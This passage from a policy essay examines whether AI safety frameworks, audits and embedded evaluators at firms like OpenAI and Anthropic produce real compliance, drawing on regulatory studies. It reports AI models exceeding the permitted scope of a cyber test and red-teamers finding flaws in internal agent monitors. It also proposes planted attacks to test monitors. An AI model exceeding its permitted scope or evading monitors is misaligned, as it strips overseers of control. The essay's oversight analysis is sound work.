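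Courts have almost never given this discount. The US Sentencing Commission counted only 11 organisations that received it in about thirty years. The larger reward probably comes earlier, when prosecutors decide whether to charge the company. Edelman is also more willing than Krawiec to accept that procedures can work, since a complaints office set up for show may hire people who take the job seriously.

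### Planning rules that worked for a while

Laws like California's SB 53, which tell a company to write a safety framework and follow it, are a form of management-based regulation, in which the state requires a plan and the company writes it. The best-known study of such rules found that they changed what factories did, so paper compliance is not inevitable.

Fourteen US states passed laws that made factories study how they used toxic chemicals, set their own goals for reducing them and write a plan. The factories generally didn't have to carry out the plan. In *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007), Lori Bennear compared factories in these states with factories elsewhere, using data on about 31,000 factories. Toxic releases fell by roughly 30% relative to the comparison group, and factories under the laws were more likely to reduce pollution at its source. The effect disappeared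 after about six years.

Planning probably helped because managers found waste they hadn't noticed. A factory that finds solvent leaking from a valve saves money by fixing the valve. By the third or fourth plan, it has made the cheap repairs, and the staff may just copy the previous plan and change the date.

Part of the reported fall in releases may not be real, because a factory only has to report a chemical if it uses more than a certain amount. If that amount is 10,000 pounds a year and the factory cuts its use from 10,500 to 9,500, its releases disappear from the data even though it still pollutes almost as much. In a later study, Bennear estimated that these thresholds could explain up to 40% of the apparent decline in Massachusetts.

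AI safety frameworks lack two things that probably helped the factories. Fixing a leak saves the factory money, but an AI developer may save nothing by preventing a cyberattack on strangers. Factories also had to report their releases in pounds every year, so a researcher could check whether the plans had worked. AI developers publish no comparable figure for risk.

#### India's 2% rule

A legislator might try to prevent paper compliance by putting a number in the duty. India required larger companies to spend at least 2% of their average profit over the previous three years on social projects, or explain why they hadn't. Gerner-Beuerle and colleagues describe two studies of the result. Dharmapala and Khanna (2018) found that companies below the minimum increased their reported spending, while those above it cut back towards it. Rajgopal and Tantri (2023) found that total spending fell.

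Suppose two companies each have an average profit of 1 billion rupees and must therefore spend 20 million. One previously spent 5 million and the other 50 million. If both move to the minimum, their total spending falls from 55 million to 40 million, even though both now obey the law. The company that spent 50 million may also have done so partly to stand out, which is harder once every company has to spend.

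Gerner-Beuerle and colleagues think that France's vigilance law largely avoids this problem because it sets no minimum that companies could aim for. A clear minimum tempts companies that do more to cut back, but it also lets inspectors catch those that do less. Without one, the French law is harder to enforce.

### What AI safety frameworks promise

The leading AI companies published safety frameworks before any law required them. In most of these frameworks, the company lists the dangerous abilities it will test for, sets thresholds for them, and describes the safeguards it will have in place when a model reaches each threshold. OpenAI's first version, which it published in December 2023 and called a "living document", also had a scorecard for the current level of risk and a section on governance.

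AI companies' safety promises are often vague. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria and gave them between 8% and 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%. Almost none of the companies quantified the risk they would accept or stated which model capabilities would make them pause development.

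Companies have also loosened their frameworks several times:

- In April 2025 OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a category of severe risk. It added that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.
- In May 2025, days before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed its security standard so that it no longer had to cover sophisticated insiders.
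- In February 2026, as *Time* reported, Anthropic dropped its central promise to hold back more dangerous models if it didn't have adequate safeguards ready. It promised regular risk reports instead.

Some revisions make a framework stricter, as when Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its list of risks in September 2025. But a law like SB 53, which makes companies follow their own frameworks, can't stop them from loosening those frameworks. A developer about to break its framework could apparently amend it the day before and publish the change later.

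Independent grades don't establish whether companies keep their promises. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+ in its winter 2025 index, Google DeepMind a C, and five other companies a D or lower. Its expert panel considers companies' own answers to a questionnaire, according to the institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2025 Survey* (2025). Stanford researchers award points for disclosure alone. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gives one point for naming the company's web crawler and explaining how website owners can opt out. A company could earn that point and still ignore some of the opt-outs. These grades help compare what companies publish, but they have the same weakness as the ESG ratings in the French studies.

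### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking California's SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI denied it. Nolan (2026) sets out both sides in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

OpenAI had rated the model a "high" cybersecurity risk, its first to get that rating. For such models, the framework requires safeguards against the model itself, in case it deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides what it can do. The Midas Project said OpenAI didn't appear to have put these in place before the release.

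OpenAI replied that it needed the extra safeguards only if a model also had "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently for long periods. The company conceded that its framework was ambiguous on this and clarified the wording in the safety report published with the model. It said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in its tests, and that internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. But OpenAI also admits that it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relies on substitute tests.

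The dispute follows Edelman's pattern closely. OpenAI wrote the rule, interpreted it when it released the model, and offered its own tests and committee as proof that it had complied. OpenAI may still have been right about the model, but nobody outside the company could easily check. The Midas Project's main evidence on this point was that an earlier, weaker model had already led public rankings for autonomous work.

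OpenAI's argument about wording is weaker. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, didn't find the framework ambiguous. Even if it was, the company could have amended it before the release. If a company can settle what its framework means after deciding to release a model, the framework hardly limits the decision. Courts often read an unclear insurance policy against the insurer that wrote it, and a state could treat safety frameworks the same way.

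California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, so the breach remains an allegation. The case still shows one benefit of making companies publish their frameworks, because an outsider could compare the promise with the release within days. But the outsider would have needed access to the model and the test results to check the claim about autonomy.

### Incident reports and whistleblowers

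Bommasani and colleagues call their approach "trust but verify". They recommend incident reporting, whistleblower protection and outside evaluation, with legal protection for the evaluators.

Unlike a framework, which sets out what a company intends to do, an incident report describes something that happened. But the company usually decides whether an event counts as an incident, so it helps if someone else also holds the evidence. On 3 August 2026, for example, the UK's AI Security Institute told OpenAI that models from OpenAI and another lab had sometimes gone beyond the permitted scope of one of the institute's cyber tests, which had begun on 25 July. OpenAI then disclosed this publicly.

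A regulator can also estimate how many incidents a company leaves out of its reports. Suppose a company has reported 12 incidents, and an inspector searches a random sample of its logs and finds 10, of which the company had reported 4. If reported incidents are no easier to find in the logs than unreported ones, the company has reported about 40% of all its incidents, so the total is about 30. The reports alone could mislead, like the official injury records in Boudreau's trial.

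An employee can know things that logs don't record, such as whether a manager pressed the safety team to finish early. In its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), OpenAI promises to protect staff who raise concerns in good faith. The company also has an anonymous reporting line and says employees may go to government agencies, including California's attorney general. AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, compared companies and considered OpenAI's published policy the most comprehensive. At the time, xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta hadn't published theirs.

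But a reporting line is the kind of procedure that Edelman studied. OpenAI's compliance, legal, employee relations and security teams handle reports of possible violations. An employee who thinks those teams are part of the problem has to report outside the company, and may risk a career in an industry with only a few leading employers. A state could learn more by interviewing randomly selected staff every year, which would also make it harder for the company to identify who had complained.

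### Who chooses the auditor

An auditor can choose which records to examine and compare them with the framework, which someone who only reads the framework can't do. If a company has promised that a safety committee will approve every release, the auditor can list the last ten releases and check that each has an approval dated before it. But an auditor who depends on the company for work has a reason to overlook a missing approval.

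The best evidence on paper compliance comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment there. Normally, each factory chose and paid its own auditor, and these auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had someone else repeat some of their measurements. Auditors in this group were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories then reduced their pollution.

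This suggests a cheap improvement to the audits that Illinois will require from 2028. The developer could pay into a fund, and the state could assign the auditor from an approved list. The list might be short, since few people have the expertise, and an auditor can't measure AI risk as directly as smoke from a chimney. But some of an auditor's work can be repeated wherever the company has kept its test data.

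### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Outside testers used to see a model mainly when it was nearly ready for release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because it arose much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend on the company's controls as much as on the model, for example on whether the company's monitors cover every use.

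Testing a company's monitoring system from the inside can reveal flaws that someone reading even an accurate description of it could miss. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had an employee spend three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents inside the company. The employee found several new vulnerabilities, which METR reported in March 2026. In October it reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety group, had done the same at OpenAI and also found new vulnerabilities.

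These exercises were short, but in September Anthropic promised evaluators continuing access, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon promised the same. According to *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic wants evaluators to know as much about its systems as it does and to hold no shares in the company. 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that six METR staff can use internal tools almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Boero (2026) explains in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions but can require some redactions.

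OpenAI's terms are narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (OpenAI, November 2026) names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe the conditions for those two assessors. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes more of Apollo's conditions.

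| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and duration | Six people, with no end date announced | Six people for four months | Approved staff for six weeks |
| Access | Close to that of the company's own risk team | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests and transcripts |
| What the company can remove | Some sensitive information | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
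| Other limits on publication | No veto | No information from staff conversations unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo confirms it independently | Nothing about models used only inside OpenAI |

All three can tell readers if redactions affected their conclusions.

#### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic gives an early idea of what better access adds. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes worked only from the company's internal report, under older terms that let Anthropic veto the review (*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). Anthropic made no redactions, but the reviewers could not check the report against other internal evidence.

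In November, METR reviewed a different part of the same report with much more access. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the risk that AI speeds up AI research dangerously. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models the company had in mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. They disagreed about whether Anthropic had applied its own framework correctly, the same kind of question that outsiders couldn't resolve in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute.

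Careful reading of a company's report can still uncover many problems. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's previous report on this risk didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey that included too few people and didn't ask detailed enough questions.

The public has to take much of the November work on trust. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The company reasonably wanted to avoid helping other developers speed up, but the redactions leave outside researchers unable to repeat the analysis. In an earlier review, METR (2026) read an unredacted Anthropic report and assessed whether the redactions were justified. A government official with the same access could do this with less risk of losing that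 access.

#### How the evaluators' independence could fail

OpenAI's limits may matter most for the risks that only an insider could find. Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish the results, so it could find a serious problem with internal deployment and be unable to tell the public. Transluce will give the full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That committee has some influence, since its head testified that it had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, welcomes the delays but sees other signs that the nonprofit's oversight isn't independent enough.

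The rules on talking to staff are also restrictive. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that colleagues reran a failed safety test until the model passed. If OpenAI won't confirm this and Apollo can't find the records, Apollo can report that OpenAI declined to attest to something, but not what the engineer said. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx said that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to employees OpenAI hasn't approved in advance.

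An evaluator can also be too close to the company it evaluates. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's assessment resembles contract work, since its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR would fail the independence rules for accountants. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them.

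Gyges is right that METR has no authority over Anthropic that the company can't withdraw, whereas a bank can't dismiss its government supervisor. But Gyges wrote before the November review, in which METR publicly questioned Anthropic's judgement about its own threshold, so the conclusion that METR can't be a meaningful check now looks too strong. A harder test will come when an evaluator's finding would delay a valuable release. A law could help by guaranteeing evaluators access and letting the state choose them. It could also require repeatable tests, so that a second team could check the first team's results. Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, considers repeatable tests important alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

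### One duty, written two ways

Suppose a legislator wants AI developers to watch what their own models do inside the company. Both duties below are invented.

| | Paper is enough | An inspector can test conduct |
|---|---|---|
| What the developer must do | Adopt, publish and follow reasonable procedures for monitoring internal use | Monitor every internal session in which a frontier model can change code or reach the internet |
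| Evidence | The procedures and an annual statement | Session logs, and harmless test attacks that an inspector plants without notice |
| Who chooses what to examine | The developer | The inspector |
| What counts as a failure | Procedures that aren't reasonable | An unmonitored session, or more than one missed attack out of 20 |
| What follows | The state may sue | Those sessions stop until the developer fixes the fault and passes a new test |

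A developer could meet the duty in the left-hand column with a well-written policy, a monitor that covers only some sessions and a committee that meets four times a year. All the developer's statements might be true. The state would have to persuade a court that the procedures weren't reasonable, and the developer would point out that other companies do much the same.

Under the right-hand duty, the inspector starts with the records of the computers that run the models and picks 100 sessions at random. (The monitor's own records would be the wrong list, because they leave out any session it missed.) If 5% of sessions are unmonitored, the chance of finding at least one is

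1 − 0.95^100 ≈ 99.4%.

The inspector then plants the attacks, for example by having a model try to copy a file it has no permission to read. A monitor that catches 99% of such attacks has about a 98% chance of passing, while one that catches 80% has about a 7% chance.

A developer could cheat by setting the monitor to flag everything. The rule should therefore count an attack as caught only if an employee stops the session within, say, an hour. Staff handling thousands of false alarms couldn't do that. The inspector also has to invent new attacks each time, or the developer will train the monitor to recognise the old ones. Inventing attacks takes skilled people, but the exercises at Anthropic and OpenAI needed only one or two for three weeks.

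India's experience also suggests that developers may let good monitors get worse. A developer whose monitor catches 99% of attacks could let it slip to 95% and still pass about three times in four. The state could publish every developer's results over several inspections, so that those with better monitors stand out. It could also raise the pass mark as the best monitors improve.
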